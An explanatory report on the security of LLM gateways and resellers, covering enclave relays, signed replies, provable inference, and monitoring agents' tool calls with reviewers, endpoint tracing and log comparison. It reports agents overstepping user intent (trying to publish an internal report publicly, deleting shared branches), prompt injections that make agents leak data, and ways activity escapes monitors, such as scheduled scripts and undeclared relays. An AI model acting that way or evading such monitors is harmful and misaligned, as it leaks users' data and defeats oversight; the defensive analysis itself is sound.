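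The computing required is unlikely to stop providers from signing replies. A single signature in sign-c took 57 millionths of a second, and meawoppl (2026) argues that every major AI company could sign its outputs immediately because the technique is ordinary public-key cryptography. Providers would still have to protect and replace signing keys, and agree on what a signature covers. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that third-party gateways cannot alter them.

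### Dishonest providers, harmful models and leaking hardware

Both designs assume that the provider is honest. AEGIS delivers the prompt in readable form to whichever company runs the model, so it would not have protected anyone from the breaches that Dragos found. A signature proves that the holder of a key vouched for a reply, but it would still be valid if the provider ran a cheaper model and signed the reply as coming from the expensive one.

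One remedy is to run the model itself in attested hardware. In June 2025, Anthropic described tools for this that allow only servers verified as trustworthy to read the data. A gateway in front of such a server could forward ciphertext without decrypting it.

Another approach is to prove mathematically which model produced a reply. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, that does this without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model and then generates a proof for each reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing it took roughly 72 times as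 much computing per graphics chip as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

That is far too slow to check every step of a coding agent, though an auditor could use it on a sample of replies. FlashProve also works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with that version's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. A provider would therefore have to change how it runs the model or accept a looser check. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

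None of these methods checks what a reply would do. If a model follows instructions hidden in a web page and produces a harmful command, AEGIS would relay the command unchanged, the command's signature would be valid, and a proof would confirm that the right model wrote it.

Enclaves also depend on hardware that can leak secrets. Xie and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing or memory use, but they acknowledge that such attacks have defeated enclaves before. An attacker who extracted the hardware's attestation key could sign a false statement for an ordinary program, and the sidecar would send that program the prompt. Similarly, anyone who stole a provider's signing key could forge replies that every client would accept.

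## Using the gateway to watch what agents do

A sealed relay like AEGIS hides traffic from the gateway's operator, so a company that installs one cannot use it to check its own agents. With an ordinary gateway, the company can read every prompt and tool call in one place. Invariant Gateway was an early product built for such monitoring. According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway* (2025), developers only had to change the address their agents sent requests to. The gateway then stored each agent's tool calls, mouse clicks and screenshots for the security team to examine.

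### What the gateway records and misses

According to LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification*, one log record can contain the messages, the reply, the model, the token count, the cost and the time. It also identifies the caller by user, team and a hash of the virtual key, and often by email address and IP address. If the agent's calls to outside tools also go through LiteLLM, the record can include each tool's name and arguments.

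These records contain the agent's report of each result, but not what a command did on the developer's machine. If the agent runs a script it has downloaded, the gateway records the command and whatever the script prints. If the script copies files to another server and prints only "done", the gateway records only the command and "done". If the agent schedules the script to run overnight, after its last request to the model, the gateway receives none of the script's output.

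The gateway also has no record of agents that use another route. A developer may connect an agent to a personal account or to a different gateway. A company can block direct connections to known providers, but this doesn't stop an agent whose model runs on the same machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a program that searches employees' computers for unapproved agents. The program detected each of 12 test agents in most runs and flagged none of nine harmless workloads. However, it cannot detect an agent if it cannot identify the agent's model service, for example when the agent uses an undeclared relay.

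### One session through LiteLLM and Splunk

Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt. Suppose the same thing happens at a company that relies on LiteLLM to catch such actions.

The agent first sends the model a request containing the error from the failed upload. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* explains that the gateway can run checks before it forwards a request, while the model is working, or after the model replies. The agent's request contains nothing suspicious, so it passes.

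The model replies with a shell command that would publish the report. The company lists the tools that agents may use, but the rules in LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* match the tool's name. If the company allows the shell tool, the guardrail lets through every shell command, including this one.

The company can also add a classifier that examines answers and tool calls together with the request that led to them. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes one from the AI security company Gray Swan.

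A classifier may flag the command too late to stop it. When a custom check is set to run after a streamed reply, LiteLLM normally starts it once the agent has received the whole reply. By then, an agent on auto-approval could have published the report. Some built-in checks can block the command because they hold back the stream until they finish, but the agent has to wait for the whole reply.

When Invariant's gateway blocks a reply, it sends the agent an error instead. Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* explains that the error identifies the rule and the part of the conversation that broke it, so the agent's software can respond sensibly. The gateway also starts evaluating its rules while the model is still working, which shortens the wait.

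The operator must also decide what happens if a check fails. By default, the Gray Swan check lets traffic through in that case. LiteLLM records whether each check passed the content, flagged it, blocked or changed it, failed to respond, or never ran, so an operator can search for calls that went unchecked.

The company can send these records to Splunk, a system for storing and searching security logs. Soto's *TA LLM Gateway* (2026) is an add-on that converts records from LiteLLM and another gateway, Bifrost, into a common format. It has built-in categories for errors, high token use, activity outside working hours and retries. A midday command to publish a report fits none of these, so the company would need its own alert for calls that the classifier flagged. An analyst who receives the alert can then combine the user, prompt, tool call and response status into one timeline, as Soto suggests.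 The add-on is at an early stage, and its listing for version 0.3.7 shows 14 downloads.

### Destination, pattern and meaning

The simplest checks cover who is calling, which model they want and which addresses a tool call names. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's network policy for its own coding agents allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

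A second level of checks looks for patterns, such as the standard prefix of a cloud provider's keys or a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. These checks are fast and their results are easy to explain, but they detect only patterns that someone has thought to list.

Semantic monitoring evaluates what a message means and what an action would cause. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email search that returns a message telling the agent to delete a project folder. Even if the message contains no known attack phrase, a monitor could detect that the tool has returned an instruction where the agent expected data.

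The command to publish the report could pass the first two levels because the developer has a valid virtual key, the company may use the same code-sharing site every day, and the report is ordinary prose with no passwords or keys. The command fails the third level because the developer wanted the report on an internal drive and the agent is about to make it public.

A semantic monitor may need information that is not in the conversation. Anthropic improved its classifier by including in the input whether the destination of an upload was public or private, since the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. A program on the developer's machine can look this up, but a gateway has only the text it receives unless the company connects it to other systems.

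### How accurate are the reviewers?

Few published measurements come from gateways in production, but several studies have tested classifiers and language-model reviewers on users' requests and agents' tool calls, which gateways also receive.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions.

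On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of excessive actions that the reviewer missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

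An independent test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode lets some actions, such as edits inside the project, skip the reviewer, but it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that should have reached the reviewer.

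In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions released by Meta for having a model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two models on recorded sessions from AgentDojo and from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions.

The other two measurements in the table come from studies with different aims. *SilentCall* (2026) used a small classifier that reads only a tool's name and arguments. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for agents failing at their tasks rather than for attacks.

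| Reviewer | Tested on | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Real excessive actions and ordinary calls | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo sessions | 90.0% | 17.3% |
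| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo sessions | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift sessions | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| Small classifier in *SilentCall* | Shell commands | 100% | 16.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Failing agents | 54.8% | 5.2% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because some tests count single actions and others count whole sessions. The results also depend heavily on the test material. With the same instructions and model, AlignmentCheck raised false alarms eight times as often on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo.

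Detectors trained on examples were even less reliable on new material. Abbasi and colleagues trained five on AgentDrift, and none could tell hijacked from harmless AgentDojo sessions better than chance. One was nearly perfect when the researchers both trained and tested it on AgentDojo, but it could rely on a few fixed attack phrases in those sessions. A company therefore needs to test a detector on its own agents' traffic before trusting a published score.

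A low rate of successful attacks may also be due more to the agent's model than to the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. The difference is clearer in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded in Auto-review mode. That mode combines a reviewer with a sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of the difference.

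### Ten harmful calls in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful calls and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the false-alarm rate is better than any in the table. On an average day, the monitor produces:

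- true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is therefore true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alarm every two days. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless call in 100,000.

Axelsson described this problem for network intrusion detection in 2000. Abbasi and colleagues cite that work and calculate that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, a far higher rate than in the invented example, only 9.6% of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be true with Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo.

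At five minutes each, the thousand false alarms would take analysts about 83 hours a day, or full-time work for ten people. The analysts would probably also become less attentive after hundreds of harmless alarms, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with permission prompts.

False alarms from automatic blocking do less harm if the agent can recover. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day would have one wrongly blocked about every five days. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way, according to Anthropic. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm would do much more harm if it ended the whole session or blocked an urgent repair to a live system.

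A company can reduce the analysts' work by having a second reviewer examine only the flagged calls. If this reviewer kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about nine true and ten false alarms would remain each day. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the second reviewer does equally well on calls that the first one misjudged. Anthropic's two-stage reviewer removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let more of the dangerous actions through.

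The company can also handle actions according to the damage they could do. It might block every attempt to send secrets outside the company, hold irreversible deletions for approval, and only log unusual but reversible changes. Analysts could then review the logged changes by session instead of one call at a time.

OpenAI has kept the number of alerts manageable when monitoring its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system examined tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The system reviews actions after they happen, so it does not block them. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is weak evidence about its detection rate, because employees may have missed the same cases as the monitor.

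### Watching from the machine, the tools or the provider

A monitor on the agent's machine can record the actions that a gateway misses. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside an operating system's core. It copies the agent's messages just before encryption and just after decryption. It also records which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.

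AgentSight then connects each reply to the actions that followed. It traces which program started which, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches file names and addresses in the reply with those in the actions. A second language model examines the combined record for signs of an attack.

In one test, the researchers asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. Monitoring slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% across three other tasks. But Zheng and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how well the second model would work in everyday use.

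*AgentLoupe* (2026) presents a newer system that relies less on timing. It numbers each new prompt and attaches that number to the programs, files and connections that result from the prompt. A company has to install either kind of monitor on every machine it wants to watch, and an intruder with full control of a machine could turn the monitor off.

Checks on tool calls cover an agent's actions on other systems. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* describes checks that run before, during or after a call to an outside tool, including checks on the result before the model receives it. A service such as GitHub also keeps a record of what an account changed, whichever route the agent used to reach its model. But the service usually doesn't have the user's request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. GitHub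 would receive a valid command from an authorised account, and nothing in the command would show that the user might have meant only local copies.

The provider has the model's original reply and can monitor all the customers who use its models. It receives neither traffic to other companies' models nor records of what happens on the agent's machine. Splunk's *Close AI Monitoring Blind Spots With OpenAI and Anthropic Add-Ons* recommends combining providers' records with gateway logs and activity on local machines.

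### When a gateway falsifies its own log

An intruder who controls a gateway also controls what it records, so a clean log from a compromised gateway is no evidence that the agents were safe. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* explains that an administrator can stop LiteLLM from writing spending logs to its database, or leave out chosen details, without changing the program. An intruder who can run code on the server could also write false entries. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with monitoring data as a threat.

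Independent records can expose the tampering. If a gateway alters a tool call, the provider's records contain the original and the agent's machine has a record of the altered version, so no entry in the gateway's log can match both. The intruder could delete the entry, but the provider would still have a record of the missing request.

To make this comparison, investigators have to match records of the same call. They can use the identifier LiteLLM gives each call, but a compromised gateway could change it, so they should also compare times and contents. Uncompromised gateways also reformat replies, so comparing the names and arguments of the tool calls works better than comparing the exact text.

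The company also has to collect the other records without sending them through the gateway. It can copy each new entry in the gateway's log to a separate append-only system. An intruder could still falsify new entries, but the earlier ones would survive, including any that recorded the break-in.

A company with its own provider account may be able to get the provider's log directly, but a reseller's customer usually cannot, because the account belongs to the reseller or to someone further along the chain.

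## Should the channel be trusted, verified or judged by its content?

A company that monitors its agents through a gateway needs the operator to be honest and the gateway to be uncompromised, and the cases of 2026 give reasons to doubt both. Some security companies and researchers advise companies to run their own gateway and secure it well. Others assume that the gateway is hostile and want cryptographic evidence that it has not read or changed anything. Companies can also treat every message as unverified, whatever its route, and judge it by the effects it would have.

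### Securing a gateway the company runs

Clark recommends keeping LiteLLM on an internal network, or behind a server that authenticates every caller, and guarding it as one of the company's most sensitive stores of credentials. He also advises companies to inventory their gateways, because development teams often install them without a security review. Obsidian Security advises companies to route traffic only through services they control or trust and to avoid unknown resellers.

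This advice assumes the operator has no reason to cheat. That assumption is reasonable when the operator is the user's employer, and the main task is then to keep intruders out.

Keeping a gateway secure takes constant work. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* counts eleven LiteLLM vulnerabilities that a database of Python security advisories added on 1 October 2026, most of them public since June. The advisories listed none of them as affecting version 1.97.0 or later. But a company that responded by installing the newest version at the wrong moment on 21 October would have received the poisoned 1.107.0.

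Authenticating the connection does not solve this problem. In Obsidian's demonstration, Claude Code was connected to the right gateway, but an intruder had already broken into it.

### Assuming the gateway is hostile

Xie and colleagues assume that the gateway's operator controls its machine and wants to read or alter the traffic. Liu and colleagues found such operators in practice and concluded that a client alone cannot prove that a gateway preserved the provider's reply. They want providers to sign replies. Xie and colleagues doubt that users can count on providers to sign them, and instead keep the gateway's readable traffic inside an enclave.

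*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* also argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem and that a defence has to suit the incentives of users, gateway operators and providers. It proposes combining existing mechanisms in stages, each of which immediately benefits those who adopt it. Incentives are an obstacle because an enclave restrains the operator who has to install it, and providers would have to do the work of signing even though much of the benefit would go to customers of other companies' gateways.

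Xie and Liu both assume that the provider and the model are honest, so neither covers harmful tool calls that the model itself produces.

### Judging a message by what it would cause

Some people judge messages by their effects because a harmful instruction can come from a reputable source over a secure connection. Among researchers, Zhang and colleagues come closest to defending this view, arguing that applications built on language models need system-level threat monitoring. In their example of an email that tells an agent to delete a project folder, the email system is genuine and the danger is what the agent would do next. But they also list tampering with monitoring data as a threat, which suggests that they would not ignore where a message came from.

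Semantic monitoring sometimes flags harmless messages and misses malicious ones, and it cannot protect a secret that a gateway has already copied. Anyone who treats every message as unverified still needs to reach the reviewer over a connection that a hostile gateway cannot alter.

### The end-to-end argument

The case for checking messages at the two ends is much older than AI agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a computer network cannot completely provide some functions without the knowledge and help of the programs at its ends. (This Clark is not the Sysdig researcher.)

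"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network might damage the file, but so might a faulty disk, a software bug or a memory error on either computer. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers. The receiving program can cover all of them by reading the stored copy back, computing its checksum and sending that to the first computer, which compares it with the original's checksum. With this check, a better network reduces the number of retries but is not needed for correctness.

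Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at M.I.T., where gateways connected several local networks. Checksums protected data between gateways, but nothing protected it inside them. Programmers assumed that the checksums made the whole route reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. Their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

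TLS leaves the same gap when an agent uses a gateway, because it protects data on both connections but not inside the gateway. An end-to-end checksum can catch an accidental fault like the one at M.I.T., but a malicious gateway could compute a new checksum for its altered message, so the client needs a signature that the gateway cannot produce. Retrying can repair a damaged file but cannot erase a gateway's copy of a prompt. Confidentiality therefore requires encryption that the gateway cannot remove.

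The argument also shows the limits of a signature. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a receipt for a delivered message is of little use to a program that needs to know whether the recipient acted on it. Similarly, a developer wants the agent to do what they asked without damaging anything, which an intact reply doesn't guarantee. The information needed to check the agent's work is mostly on the machine where it runs.

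### Zero trust

Companies have traditionally guarded the edge of their network and given people broad access once they were inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out an alternative. Under zero trust, a company assumes that an attacker is already on its network. It decides on each request separately and grants only the access needed for the task. It does not trust a request just because it comes from a company-owned device or from inside the office.

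Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can walk around the boarding area. They want the area where trust is automatic to be as small as possible, with checks close to what they protect.

An agent that executes everything its gateway delivers implicitly trusts all of the gateway's output. A company applying zero trust to agents could instead treat each tool call as a new request to use a file, a code repository or an outside server.

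In their guidance on zero trust, Rose and colleagues base access decisions on such things as the user's identity, the device's software, the time, and departures from normal behaviour. A forged tool call that runs on the developer's laptop under the developer's account could pass all of these checks. The guidance is a good reason to give agents narrow permissions, but it does not explain how to decide whether a permitted upload is what the user wanted.

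Two of its principles also favor different kinds of gateway. The first is to protect the confidentiality and integrity of all communication, which favors a sealed gateway. The second is to collect as much information as possible about network traffic and access requests and use it to improve security, which favors a gateway that logs everything.

### An authentic reply can be harmful

Whether a reply is authentic and whether it is safe to act on are separate questions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a project's software packages, and the model provider signs its replies.

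| Reply | Example | Signature check | Review of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic and harmless | The model installs the version the developer wanted | Passes | Should pass |
| Authentic and harmful | Hidden text in a package's instructions makes the model upload a password file | Passes | May catch it |
| Altered and harmless | The gateway puts a masked customer name back into the reply | Fails | Should pass |
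| Altered and harmful | The gateway replaces the requested version with one that has a known flaw | Fails | May miss it |

Prompt injection produces authentic but harmful replies, so signatures would not have stopped any of the successful injections in Luo and colleagues' tests. An authentic reply can also be harmful without an attacker, as when Anthropic's agent tried to publish an internal report after an upload failed.

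An altered reply may be safer than the original. If a company's gateway replaces a dangerous command with an error message, a client that requires the provider's signature will reject the error message. This does little harm, because the agent still doesn't run the command. Rejecting every reply in which the gateway has restored a masked name would be much more disruptive, so the company would need a way to approve that change.

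Signatures help most against altered and harmful replies, because a forged command to install an ordinary package can look genuine to a reviewer. A signature check can detect the change regardless of the command's content.

The agent should therefore run a tool call only if it passes both checks. Keeping the results separate also helps investigators. They can examine the gateway when a signature fails, or the model and the material it had read when a harmful command has a valid signature.

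### Is encrypted traffic to a reputable provider safe?

A company might connect its agents directly to a well-known provider instead of using a gateway. This removes one party that can read the traffic, but outsiders may still learn something from it, and some of what is sent to the provider may not be legitimate. Microsoft published evidence on both points in November 2025.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper, such as an internet carrier or someone on the same wireless network, can infer the topic of an encrypted conversation. The attack uses the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces of a streamed reply, which differ between topics.

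In *Whisper Leak*, a technical paper covering 28 models, McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. They used 100 versions of the question, keeping 20 for testing, and 11,716 unrelated questions. For many of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms.

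Microsoft also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 50% of those conversations without any false alarms for many models. Microsoft cautions that this is a projection, and the data are too limited to establish such a low false-alarm rate. Even if a classifier had made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce two or three false alarms in 10,000 conversations, and at most one correct alarm.

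Providers can reduce the leak. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had already added protections when Microsoft published its findings. OpenAI adds random text of varying length to streamed replies, and Microsoft found that its own version of this measure made the attack impractical.

A gateway can weaken such protections. Xie and colleagues note that even their relay repackages replies for the client, so padding that a provider applies only to the encrypted connection is lost. OpenAI's extra text is part of the message, so a relay that copies every byte should preserve it, but a gateway that translates replies may remove it.

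The other report, Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), describes malware that received commands and returned results through OpenAI's service. Microsoft found it in July 2025 while investigating attackers who had been inside an organisation for months, apparently to spy. The malware exchanged messages through an ordinary feature for building AI assistants, and did not use a language model or exploit a flaw in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI disabled the account and key that it believed the attackers had used.

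A firewall that allows all connections to OpenAI would have let this traffic through. Reading the messages would not have revealed the commands either, because the malware encrypted them separately. The case is therefore evidence against both trusting a reputable destination and relying on content alone.

Other evidence could still have exposed the malware. Microsoft gives defenders a search that lists each program connecting to OpenAI, with the number of machines and days on which it did so. A company can also allow only its gateway to contact model providers. This would block malware that contacts a provider directly with its own key, although malware with a stolen virtual key might still be able to use the gateway.

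### Sealing a gateway prevents it from monitoring

A sealed gateway cannot detect a dangerous tool call. AEGIS leaves message sizes, timing and token counts visible, which might reveal that an agent is unusually busy at night, but not that it is about to publish a confidential report.

Monitoring conflicts with confidentiality but need not compromise integrity, because a monitor has to read tool calls but not change them. If providers signed their replies, a company's gateway could read every tool call and withhold the dangerous ones, and the agent could still detect any alteration. No major provider is known to sign tool calls yet, so companies have to choose among less complete solutions.

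A company could seal the gateway and inspect traffic on the agent's machine, where the messages are readable. In AEGIS, a small program on the developer's machine handles each request before encrypting it, and a company could add logging to that program. A monitor on the machine can also record what a command actually does, which fits the end-to-end argument. However, it would not cover an agent on an unmanaged laptop.

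The monitor could instead run inside the gateway's enclave and report only its verdicts. Users would then have to audit much more than AEGIS's 851-line relay, particularly if the monitor included a language model. A verdict with *k* possible outcomes can also disclose up to log₂ *k* bits about the messages, so a yes-or-no verdict discloses at most one bit. That matters little if the question is whether a command deletes files, but an operator who could choose the questions might learn a secret piece by piece. The monitor's rules would therefore have to be part of the program that users approve, and a company that often changed its rules would need frequent approvals.

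The remaining choice is to let someone trusted read the traffic. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a gateway cannot avoid this entirely as long as providers accept only readable prompts, because some program on the route has to handle the plaintext. In AEGIS that program is a short relay that users can audit, but in most companies it is the whole gateway, whose administrators can also read the traffic.

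A company that manages its developers' machines is probably best off today letting its own gateway read the traffic and keeping independent records on the machines. The company keeps central logging and budgets, and a compromised gateway cannot erase all the evidence. Sealing the traffic is more useful when a stranger runs the gateway, because the user does not want that operator to monitor them.

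### Company gateways, aggregators and resellers

| | Company's own gateway | Hosted aggregator | Unknown reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Staff time for updates, monitoring and key management | Usage fees and sharing prompts with outside companies | Often a low price, with little assurance about anything else |
| Typical failure | An intrusion or a malicious update | A leak at a hosting company the customer did not choose | Altered replies, stolen secrets or a cheaper model |
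| After a failure | The company can search its logs and replace its keys | The customer can rely on a contract but needs the aggregator's help to investigate | The customer may be unable to identify the operator |

Running a gateway makes most sense for a company that can keep it updated and wants to monitor its agents. A small team without security staff may be safer connecting directly to one provider, because it would have no gateway database to protect. The team would lose central budgets and easy switching between models, but these may matter little to a team of five.

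A company that uses an aggregator replaces some of this work with trust in a business. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* argues that such trust needs an outside basis, such as a known team, a contract or a legal system in which the customer can enforce its rights. Good reviews on a marketplace are not enough. OpenRouter meets this standard better than an anonymous seller, and it notified customers after the leaks that Dragos found. Customers can reduce their exposure by choosing the hosting company themselves, but they lose some of the automatic switching that makes an aggregator useful.

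A developer whose model use would cost $200 a month at official prices would save $2,040 to $2,280 a year with a reseller that charges 5% to 15% of those prices, like the discounted Claude service described earlier. If the chance of a malicious gateway is 2%, roughly the injection rate that Liu and colleagues found, the saving is worth the risk only if an attack would cost the developer less than about $100,000 to $115,000. This estimate favors the reseller because it ignores copied prompts and model substitution. However, the 2% comes mostly from free gateways and may not apply to a particular seller.

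A hobbyist with nothing valuable on the machine might accept that risk, but a company usually should not, because one developer's laptop can hold credentials for its source code and cloud accounts.

Cryptography could make resellers safer, but only if the reseller or the provider cooperates. Business customers could insist on an attested gateway, but people who use resellers because they have no other access to a model have little power to demand one.

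Those users can limit what a malicious reply could do by running the agent in a sandbox without valuable credentials, turning off auto-approval and keeping confidential files out of the project. The reseller can still read everything the agent sends.
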